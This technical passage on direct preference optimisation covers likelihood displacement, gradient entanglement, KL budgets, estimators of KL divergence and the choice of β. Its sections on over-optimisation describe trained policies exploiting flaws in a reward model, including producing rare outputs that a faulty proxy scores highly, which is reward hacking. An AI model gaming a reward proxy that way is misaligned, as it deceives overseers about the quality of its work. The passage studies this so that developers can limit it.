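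Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue in *3D-Properties* that the lost probability instead disperses at random among responses outside the data. They trained a small network to pick among ten responses, two of which appeared in no preference pair. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. But eight of the ten responses started with equal probabilities of 0.12, and the softmax rule predicts spreading when a distribution is that flat. Language models usually have peaked predictions, and the measured rise in the greedy response's probability suggests that squeezing describes them better.

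Yan and colleagues also argue that the gradient on a rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability itself, but it does not make the updates to the model's parameters grow without limit. The DPO gradient with respect to log-probabilities has the same size for the chosen and rejected responses, and it shrinks as the margin grows.

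### When the chosen answer is a single word

Squeezing does not explain every fall in the probability of chosen answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for such falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed the fall in the preferred answer's probability on limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long answers or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. To remove most of these complications, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and limited the answers to one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO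 and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |

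The last case is benign because the answer still expresses agreement, and only the word's capitals or spacing change. In the others, some of the probability went to answers with a different meaning. Training OLMo to answer "No" instead of "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Similar falls in probability occurred in base models that had not been through supervised fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning is not a necessary cause.

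Based on the softmax alone, we would expect the opposite. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the upward and downward pushes combine as in the example with B and D, and the preferred token should gain probability. This assumes that the input to the final layer stays fixed, but that input changes during a full training run.

A model summarises the text so far in a vector called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's unembedding. The logits of other tokens rise or fall depending on how well their unembeddings align with that difference.

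In an invented two-dimensional example, the vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, 2), which cancels out their shared negative meaning. The inner product with this difference is 2 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes", so moving in this direction raises the logit of "Yes" twice as fast as that of "No". Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues often found that the difference had a large component unrelated to the preferred token.

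### Entanglement between similar answers

Longer answers add another source of interference, because a change to the parameters that affects one answer also affects the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step then has these approximate effects:

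change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

C is positive and combines the learning rate, β and the weight on the pair. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², so the gap between the two log-probabilities grows unless the gradients are equal. But the chosen answer's log-probability rises only if the inner product g⁺·g⁻ is smaller than ‖g⁺‖². Suppose g⁺ and g⁻ have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their inner product is 4.8, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.8C and the rejected answer's by −4.2C. Both fall, and the gap widens by 3.4C.

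If the chosen answer has the larger gradient, a large inner product between the two gradients can also make both answers more likely, which is a problem when training is meant to suppress the rejected answer. On Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the probabilities of both answers rose overall in a run with Mistral 7B and fell in a run with Llama-3 8B. They often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which is the condition for both probabilities to fall.

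The inner products are large partly because the chosen and rejected answers share words. For example, the chosen answer might be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected answer the same sentence with "negative". The upward and downward pushes cancel on the words before the one that differs. At that word, training raises the probability of "positive". It also pushes the words "sentiment based on my judgement" up when they follow "positive" and down when they follow "negative".

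The model treats these two contexts as nearly the same, so the pushes again mostly cancel. In a simplified model, Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared words are at least as likely in the chosen answer as in the rejected one. Training pushes a token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so under this assumption the downward push from the rejected answer is larger than the upward push from the chosen one. The chosen answer loses more probability when more shared words follow the difference.

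In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the contrasting words "Positive" and "Negative" had negative similarity, while those for some of the words shared by both answers had a similarity close to one.

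In the tests with shared endings, however, chosen answers lost probability even though the inner product had not crossed the threshold at which the equations predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the small-step approximation is too loose. The inner product therefore helps explain which pairs are vulnerable but doesn't reliably predict when a fall begins.

Razin and colleagues derived a similar measure that is cheap enough to calculate for a whole dataset. Add up the model's hidden embeddings along the chosen answer to get a vector S⁺, and do the same along the rejected answer to get S⁻. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

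CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, but uses sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For every model, the probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

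In the same test, two simpler measures did not predict the falls in probability: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the similarity of the answers' final hidden embeddings. The CHES score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to select training data.

### Why chosen likelihood can fall in a healthy run

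If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen answers, the average log-ratio of the policy to the reference on those answers is roughly minus the forward KL divergence between the two models. Any change in the policy, good or bad, therefore tends to lower the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers, which is why Rafailov and colleagues (2024) expect it to fall.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a good answer half the time and a mediocre one the other half, and the chosen answers in the data have the same mix. DPO then moves the policy to 90 per cent good answers. The good answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 nats and the mediocre one's falls by 1.61, so the average over chosen answers falls by 0.51 nats even though the model has improved.

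On this reading, the fall of 11.90 nats on Pythia-410M estimates forward KL, to the extent that the reference had learned to imitate the chosen answers. It indicates how far the policy moved but not whether the move helped, since win rates in the 2024 summarisation runs rose and then fell as this quantity grew.

The argument concerns an average, so it does not justify a collapse in the probability of a particular good answer. It also applies only when chosen answers resemble ordinary samples from the reference model. If a developer samples two answers from the model and labels the better one as chosen, the chosen answers are better than typical samples, and their likelihood does not have to fall. The argument also does not show where the probability went. The OLMo model that moved from "No" to "Yes" had a large forward KL on that prompt, and its answer was wrong.

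### Effects on generated text

Razin and colleagues show most clearly that displacement can change what a model writes. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, the model wrote two answers. The researchers ranked refusal above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. Because both models already refused often, more than 70 per cent of the pairs were two refusals.

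DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The rejected answers came from the models themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent the failure.

Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. A smaller dataset might have limited the damage by changing the model less, but that alone would not explain an improvement, so similarity between the answers is a convincing cause. However, the failure was in the content of the model's answers, and a model can comply with an unsafe request in fluent text.

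To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland included the rejected answers in the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen1.5-1.8B, so that DPO would later push down answers that already had a high probability. The greedy response then gained less probability during DPO, and other responses fell more slowly. They used two AI judges to compare the resulting models with conventionally trained ones on 1,000 test questions.

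| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, which supports a link between squeezing and answer quality. The extra fine-tuning may also have helped in other ways, since it exposed the model to twice as many answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found that the same change on Pythia-410M reduced the fall in log-probability from 27.55 to 20.27 nats for unrelated responses, but left it at about 12 nats for chosen responses.

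Yan and colleagues found similar evidence in one model but less clear evidence in another. They trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems with on-policy or off-policy answers. The likelihood of rejected answers fell most slowly when both answers in a pair were on-policy, and those runs also scored best. The 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32 per cent of problems before training, 37 per cent after on-policy training and 27 per cent after off-policy training. The 33-billion-parameter model improved from 44 to 47 per cent with either kind of training, so a fast fall in the likelihood of rejected answers did not prevent an improvement.

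The idea that squeezing leads to repetition is still an inference. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate answers from their win-rate comparisons, so the figures above don't measure repetition. They report that degenerate answers were less common after the modified fine-tuning, but they give no count, and both kinds of model still produced them.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* tests a remedy that weakens the push on answers that are already unlikely. The remedy greatly reduced squeezing, but repetition loops were frequent with and without it. When asked to describe the sea, the standard DPO model wrote "flat" more than 50 times, and the model trained with the remedy also ended its answer in a loop. The paper attributes the loops to the small scale of training. Without a count of loops in each model's answers, it is impossible to tell whether less squeezing made them rarer.

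## Setting a KL budget and measuring what has been spent

DPO can move probability to text that appears in none of its training pairs, so the pairs alone cannot show how much a run has changed the model's writing. The KL divergence measures that change, and a KL budget limits it. The idea of a budget comes from research on RLHF, where quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows.

### Over-optimisation in RLHF

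Over-optimisation arises in RLHF because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Tracking the decline with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised against each proxy. They then checked the results with the gold model, which they had not optimised against.

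They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, the gold score relative to the starting model followed these formulas:

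reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each set of results, and a larger b means an earlier decline. The formulas are empirical, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

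The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

so the best KL divergence is d*², and the gain there is b·d*. As an illustration, a/b = 3 gives d* = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats. The ratio of 3 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it: a ratio of 2.5 puts the peak at 20 nats and a ratio of 3.5 puts it at 148. A budget that suited one run may therefore be far off for another.

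Missing the peak slightly reduces the gain less than this sensitivity might suggest. The table shows the share of the maximum gain that remains at different distances from the peak. The shares are the same for any values of a and b.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning formula | Best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
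| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Stopping at half the best divergence loses 5 to 9 per cent of the gain, while going to four times that divergence loses 39 per cent or all of it. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore set the budget on the low side.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score rose higher before it fell. Policy size mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy started from a better score and gained less.

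Gao and colleagues give two reasons why proxy and gold scores diverge: noise in the proxy score, and the proxy's poor scoring of unfamiliar answers. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the reversal mainly to the poor scoring of unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

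### The win-rate curve for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same curve would appear. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. IPO targets a fixed margin, while SLiC stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches 1. The tests used the one-pass Pythia summarisation runs described earlier, with seven values of β for each loss and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

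Under all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Single runs followed the same pattern, and those with a small β, which allows a loose KL budget, peaked after about a quarter of the data.

Model size had a large effect. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference, won fewer comparisons and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size barely affected the peak. A likely reason for the difference is that in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy is also a poor reward model.

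SLiC's results resembled DPO's, even though widening a margin beyond 1 does not lower SLiC's loss. Limiting the margin was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation in these runs.

Length was one feature the models exploited. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a generated summary predicted its log-ratio much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. But length does not account for the whole decline. When they added a correction for length to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the models still over-optimised, perhaps more than before.

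To describe the curve, they fitted the reinforcement learning formula with win rates in place of gold scores. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. We therefore cannot tell from the data which of these two formulas suits DPO, and they diverge widely beyond the peak. Neither can hold at very large KL, because both eventually fall below zero and a win rate cannot.

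With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints could be chance. The overall rise and fall in win rate is much better supported, because it recurs across losses and model sizes.

Evidence from newer models is thinner. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic-HH with DPO and SLiC. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* compares DPO with a more cautious method on Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. It consistently beat DPO on the three smaller models and performed well on Yi-34B. This suggests that DPO still relies too much on uncertain preferences in models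 of this size, but the comparison does not show the KL at which performance peaks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone training a current model has to measure where its peak is.

Decline is common enough that a developer should expect it, but it depends on the kind of error and on how far training goes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in calling eventual decline "a structural guarantee" when the objective is an imperfect proxy. The largest IPO model showed almost no decline over the range tested, and the simple noise described above slows progress without reversing it.

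### How the useful budget grows with the data

More preference data should make it safe to move further from the reference. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and that adding data beyond that point improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. They did not find a clean formula for the effect of data size.

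Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. A developer has M comparisons and may move K nats from a starting policy that has no information about the rewards. The average gain is then at most

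σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The two terms inside the minimum come from the KL budget and the data. Favouring better responses increases KL divergence, and a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of 2pM normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean, and the data give no evidence that any response outside them is better than average. Once K exceeds log(2pM), a larger budget therefore does not raise the limit on the gain.

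Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit. They conclude that the budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), which is very slow. If p = 1, the data term is 12.1 nats for 92,000 comparisons, and doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by 37 per cent.

To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data and recorded the highest gold score each could achieve. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, different formulas explained the following shares of the variation in peak gain.

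| Peak gain assumed to grow with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment firmly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but at this size it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin.

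Applying this result to DPO requires caution. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of answers by proxy score, and neither method trains a policy. Their best-of-n tests stopped at n = 8,192, or 8 nats, whereas the one-pass DPO runs of Song and colleagues ended at 45 and 69 nats. Training also adds KL divergence through changes unrelated to reward. The result is therefore a better guide to how a budget should grow than to its size in nats, and a developer who doubles the dataset has little reason to double the budget.

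Data collected during training may help more. Gao and colleagues considered splitting a run into k stages and training a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gain rises by b·d·log k. In the example with a/b = 3, four stages would more than double the gain at a distance of 7.4. They did not test this calculation. It looks optimistic, since Wang and colleagues describe later work in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

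### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly for a language model, because it averages over every response the policy could write. The simplest estimate is the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the current policy, one for each of a few hundred held-out prompts.

The responses must come from the policy's full distribution, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding or a lower temperature draws text from a different distribution, so the average no longer estimates the right quantity. Using the chosen responses from the dataset is a worse mistake, because the average then tracks the forward KL instead.

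Individual log-ratios can be negative even though the true KL divergence cannot. Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1 at some position, while the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Nine times in ten the policy samples A, and the log-ratio is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. Otherwise it samples B, and the log-ratio is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. The KL divergence at that position is the average, 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.23 nats.

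If a response has 50 positions like this one, its expected log-ratio is 11.3 nats, and individual responses vary around that with a standard deviation of 3.8. The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of responses, so four responses would give 11.3 ± 1.9 nats and 100 would give 11.3 ± 0.4.

A better estimator removes some of this variation. The policy and the reference already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so the software can calculate the exact average of 0.23 instead of recording 0.41 or −1.39, then add these averages along the sampled response. In the example, all 50 positions are identical, so a single response gives the correct total. In real text, the average at each position depends on the earlier tokens, so the total still varies somewhat between responses.

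Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that this token-by-token estimator has the correct average, is never negative and never has a higher variance than the simple one. They tested it on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation for one response to each of 512 prompts.

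| Estimator | KL divergence (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Token by token | 6.76 | 0.11 |
| Schulman's estimator | 6.28 | 2.54 |

The token-by-token method has a little under half the variance of the simple average, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision. Both are accurate enough here for setting a budget. However, the standard deviations come from repeated sampling on the same 512 prompts, so they leave out some variation that different prompts would add.

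Schulman's estimator, which is common in RLHF software, adds π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio so that no single estimate is negative. The added term averages zero over all responses. Once the policy has moved far from the reference, however, the ratio is close to zero for most sampled responses, so the term is close to −1, and only a few rare responses with enormous ratios bring the average back to zero. The estimate can be up to 1 nat too low if the sample misses these responses, and far too high if it includes one. Amini and colleagues found the worst instability on neutral and negative prompts, where the rare responses were negative reviews that the reference model would readily have written. They attribute the estimator's low average to numerical problems in computing the ratio.

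Some software reports the divergence per token instead of per response, dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens. This makes it easier to compare tasks with different answer lengths. At 0.23 nats per token, the divergence is about 11 nats for a 50-token summary and about 113 nats for a 500-token answer, so a per-response budget that suits summaries would be far too tight for long answers.

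The average KL per token can also stay low after a collapse. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens that add 1 nat each and then repeats a phrase for 480 tokens. Once the repetition has begun, the reference model may also assign high probability to its continuing, so these tokens might add only 0.01 nats each. The response totals 24.8 nats but averages only 0.05 per token, well below the healthy summary in the example. It is safer to record the total, the average per token and the response length together.

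### Turning measurements into a budget

A developer who has measured the KL divergence and a quality score for several checkpoints can plot quality against d and look for the peak. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives R/d = a − b log d, where R is the improvement over the starting model. This is a straight line in log d, so linear regression can estimate a and b.

Suppose the win rate has risen by 11.4 percentage points at 9 nats and by 14.5 points at 36 nats. These values give a ≈ 6 and b ≈ 2, so the formula puts the peak at about 55 nats. But the measurement at 36 nats could easily be off by 2 points if it came from 256 prompts. A rise of 12.5 points there would put the predicted peak at 26 nats, and a rise of 16.5 points would put it at 184 nats.

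The fitted formula is therefore useful for smoothing results on both sides of a peak, but it is poor at predicting a peak that no run has reached. A pilot run should continue until quality clearly falls. For later runs with the same reference model, loss and type of data, the developer can then set the budget somewhat below the KL at which quality peaked.

### DPO does not enforce the budget

β alone does not fix how much KL divergence a DPO run will spend. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the restraint built into the loss weakens during training. When the log-ratio gap ρ of a pair is small, the DPO loss is approximately

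0.693 − (β/2) · ρ + (β²/8) · ρ²

The middle term favours a wider gap, while the last term penalises it. Tang and colleagues showed that reducing the average of ρ² pushes the model in the same direction as a KL penalty if the policy itself generates both responses. Ordinary DPO uses fixed responses, so this equivalence holds only while the policy resembles the model that generated them.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that when the responses come from the reference model, the gradient of the squared term includes a part that lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. This part grows with the forward KL, so as the policy drifts from the reference, the term that should limit the drift increasingly moves probability away from the responses in the data.

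They checked this on a problem with four possible responses by comparing the gradient of the squared term with that of a true KL penalty. At high β the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. At low β the agreement fell quickly and could turn negative, meaning the squared term increased the divergence it was supposed to limit.

A developer who wants a fixed budget therefore has to sample from the model during training and stop when the estimated KL divergence reaches the limit. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, stopping this way would have worked as well as a KL penalty, because the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached and the penalty only made the score stop rising earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. It also may not hold for DPO, where Song and colleagues raised win rates by adding a KL penalty computed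 on fresh samples.

### Equal divergence can mean unequal harm

The same KL divergence can have different effects under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. The researchers conclude that KL is suitable for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods trained on fixed data lost more quality than online methods as the divergence grew.

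One reason is that KL counts every change in the distribution, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose a policy begins every answer with a polite phrase that the reference uses one time in 150, and is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is 5 nats, but the harm is slight. The earlier example of a model that writes junk one time in ten had a divergence of only 1.06 nats, so a budget of 2 nats would accept that model and reject the polite one.

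### When a small divergence is not safe

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's error, the difference between the proxy reward and true quality, is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost no KL divergence and be no better than the original model.

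When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by producing extreme errors slightly more often. Suppose the reference produces responses with a reward above one million one time in a trillion, and the new policy produces them one time in 10,000. The average reward rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is less than 0.002 nats. Almost every answer is unchanged, and the high-scoring ones score well only because the reward model is faulty. With a light-tailed error, extreme rewards are so rare under the reference that reaching them requires much more divergence.

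If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. However, they doubt that real errors are independent. They found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. For one of these models, they also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring string one time in a hundred would need 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise its average reward by less than 0.03, so this exploit would be a very poor use of the budget.

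The theorem does not apply to DPO's implicit reward in the same way. The ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) has a mean of 1 over responses sampled from the reference, so the probability that such a response has a log-ratio above t is at most e^(−t). This bound rules out a heavy upper tail. If a reward model labels the pairs, DPO uses only which response scored higher, so an extremely high score has no more influence on a pair than a slightly higher one.

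The same arithmetic still matters for rare, serious failures. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer one time in a million and training raises this to one in a thousand, the KL divergence increases by about 0.006 nats. That is far below the error of any practical estimate, and a sample of 256 responses would contain no dangerous answers about 77 per cent of the time.

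## Choosing β, the learning rate, the number of passes and the data

The KL divergence between a DPO-trained model and its reference model depends on β, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the data, and changing one of these can alter the effect of the others. β causes the most confusion because published guides disagree about the direction of its effect.

### The two roles of β

Many developers raise β to keep the policy close to the reference model. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) chose a β of 0.5, which they call relatively large. They wanted chat models to avoid a topic named in the models' instructions but otherwise behave as before.

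Other papers describe the opposite effect. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates larger values of β with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, warn that a large β may let the policy move too far. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls β the strength of the KL penalty but also writes that a large β makes the policy move aggressively.

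Both descriptions can be right, because β determines both how far a pair's log-ratio gap must move before training on that pair slows down and how fast the gap moves at the start. A modelled preference probability of 0.95 needs a margin of 2.94, which is a log-ratio gap of 5.9 nats at β = 0.5, 29 nats at 0.1 and 294 nats at 0.01. If training continues until the modelled probabilities reach the same level, the model therefore moves farthest with the smallest β.

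But β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude β/2, which is 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.005 at β = 0.01. With plain gradient descent, the first step is 50 times larger at β = 0.5, so the larger β can move the model farther in a short run.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separated the two effects by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2 per cent. The run with β = 0.01 moved farther from the reference at first, but the run with β = 0.002 overtook it after the third pass and finished at 0.83 nats per token, compared with 0.54 for β = 0.01. At the smallest β, 0.0005, the model barely moved.

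Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the push on its gap falls below some tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including noise, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. The gap at which training stops is then

gap = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is below twice the tolerance τ, the push is too weak from the start to move the model. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. In the HelpSteer3 runs, τ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak at a β of about 0.003. For that τ, the formula gives a gap of 59 per cent of the peak at β = 0.01, 11 per cent at 0.1 and 3 per cent at 0.5.

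Over the range most developers use, a larger β therefore kept the model closer to the reference model. However, a short run or a low learning rate raises τ, which can reverse this effect. For example, if τ were 0.02, the formula would give a gap of 8 nats at β = 0.05 and 14 nats at β = 0.1.

Most developers train language models with AdamW, which, like RMSProp, rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. This cancels much of β's effect on training speed, so the usual advice to raise β to keep the model closer to the reference normally holds. The cancellation fails when β is very small, and Kruzhilov found that training with AdamW also stalled at such values. All these experiments used small models and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

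β also makes losses misleading to compare, because the loss depends only on β times the gap. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates by about 14 percentage points. A developer choosing between values of β should therefore compare KL divergence and generated text.

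Dividing the loss by β removes β's effect on the size of the gradient and leaves the optimum unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by β. Kruzhilov recommends the change because it makes settings easier to interpret. He found no significant difference in quality once the learning rates matched.

### Answers that differ in only a few tokens

The most direct comparison of β and writing quality comes from Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*. They trained Gemma-3-12B to stop using 1,000 overused words and phrases. Each preference pair contained two possible next tokens for the same unfinished story. The rejected token began an overused phrase, and the chosen token was a plausible alternative.

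One test compared β values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. At 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1 per cent, but training removed only 74.7 per cent of the overused phrases. Lower values reduced quality markedly, so in this test keeping the writing intact meant leaving about a quarter of those phrases in place.

Longer lists of phrases to remove did more damage to the model's writing. At β = 0.1, DPO removed about 81 per cent of the phrases whether the list had 2,000 or 8,000 entries. GPT-5 scored the original model's writing at 68 out of 100, compared with 63 after training with the shorter list and 55 with the longer one. The variety of the model's vocabulary fell to 91 per cent of its original level with the shorter list and 74 per cent with the longer one.

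These pairs are unusually demanding because one token must produce the whole gap, instead of many tokens across a full answer. A modelled preference of 0.95 requires the odds between the two tokens to change by a factor of about six trillion at β = 0.1, but only 19 at β = 1.0. The model also strongly favoured the rejected token, so suppressing it took a large change. The success of β = 1.0 here is therefore weak evidence for using it on pairs of full answers.

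A useful check is to divide the required gap by the number of tokens on which the answers differ. If they differ in five tokens, a modelled preference of 0.95 requires a gap of about 5.9 nats per token at β = 0.1 and 1.2 at β = 0.5. This is a reason to use a larger β when the answers are nearly identical.

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) gives a different argument for pairs with similar meanings. It keeps β at the standard 0.1 on the grounds that a larger value would hold back the new style and a smaller one would risk over-optimisation.

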